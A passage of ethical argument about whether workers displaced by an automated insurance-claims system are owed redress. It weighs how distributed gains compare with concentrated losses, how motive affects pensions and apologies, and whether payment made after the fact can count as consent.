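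The claim that redress is owed even if it doesn't reduce backlash needs an argument, since Goodin observed that nobody expects compensation for ordinary market losses. The best one is probably that everyone with an insurance policy gains a little from cheaper claims processing, while the twelve displaced workers bear most of the loss. This argument is stronger where a government has subsidised the technology, or where a company trained its system on the work of the people it then dismissed. Someone who rejects all of this can still support redress out of prudence, but has little argument left for it if it turns out not to change any votes.

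Bad motives damage some kinds of redress more than others. A pension is worth the same to Denise whoever lobbied for it, but a public apology would mean much less to her if she learned that a campaign consultant wrote it to win over her district. Money can also buy consent only from people who were able to refuse. The Spanish unions could have withheld their endorsement, so their agreement counted as consent. Denise heard of the decision after it was final, so a later payment can't make her silence count as consent.
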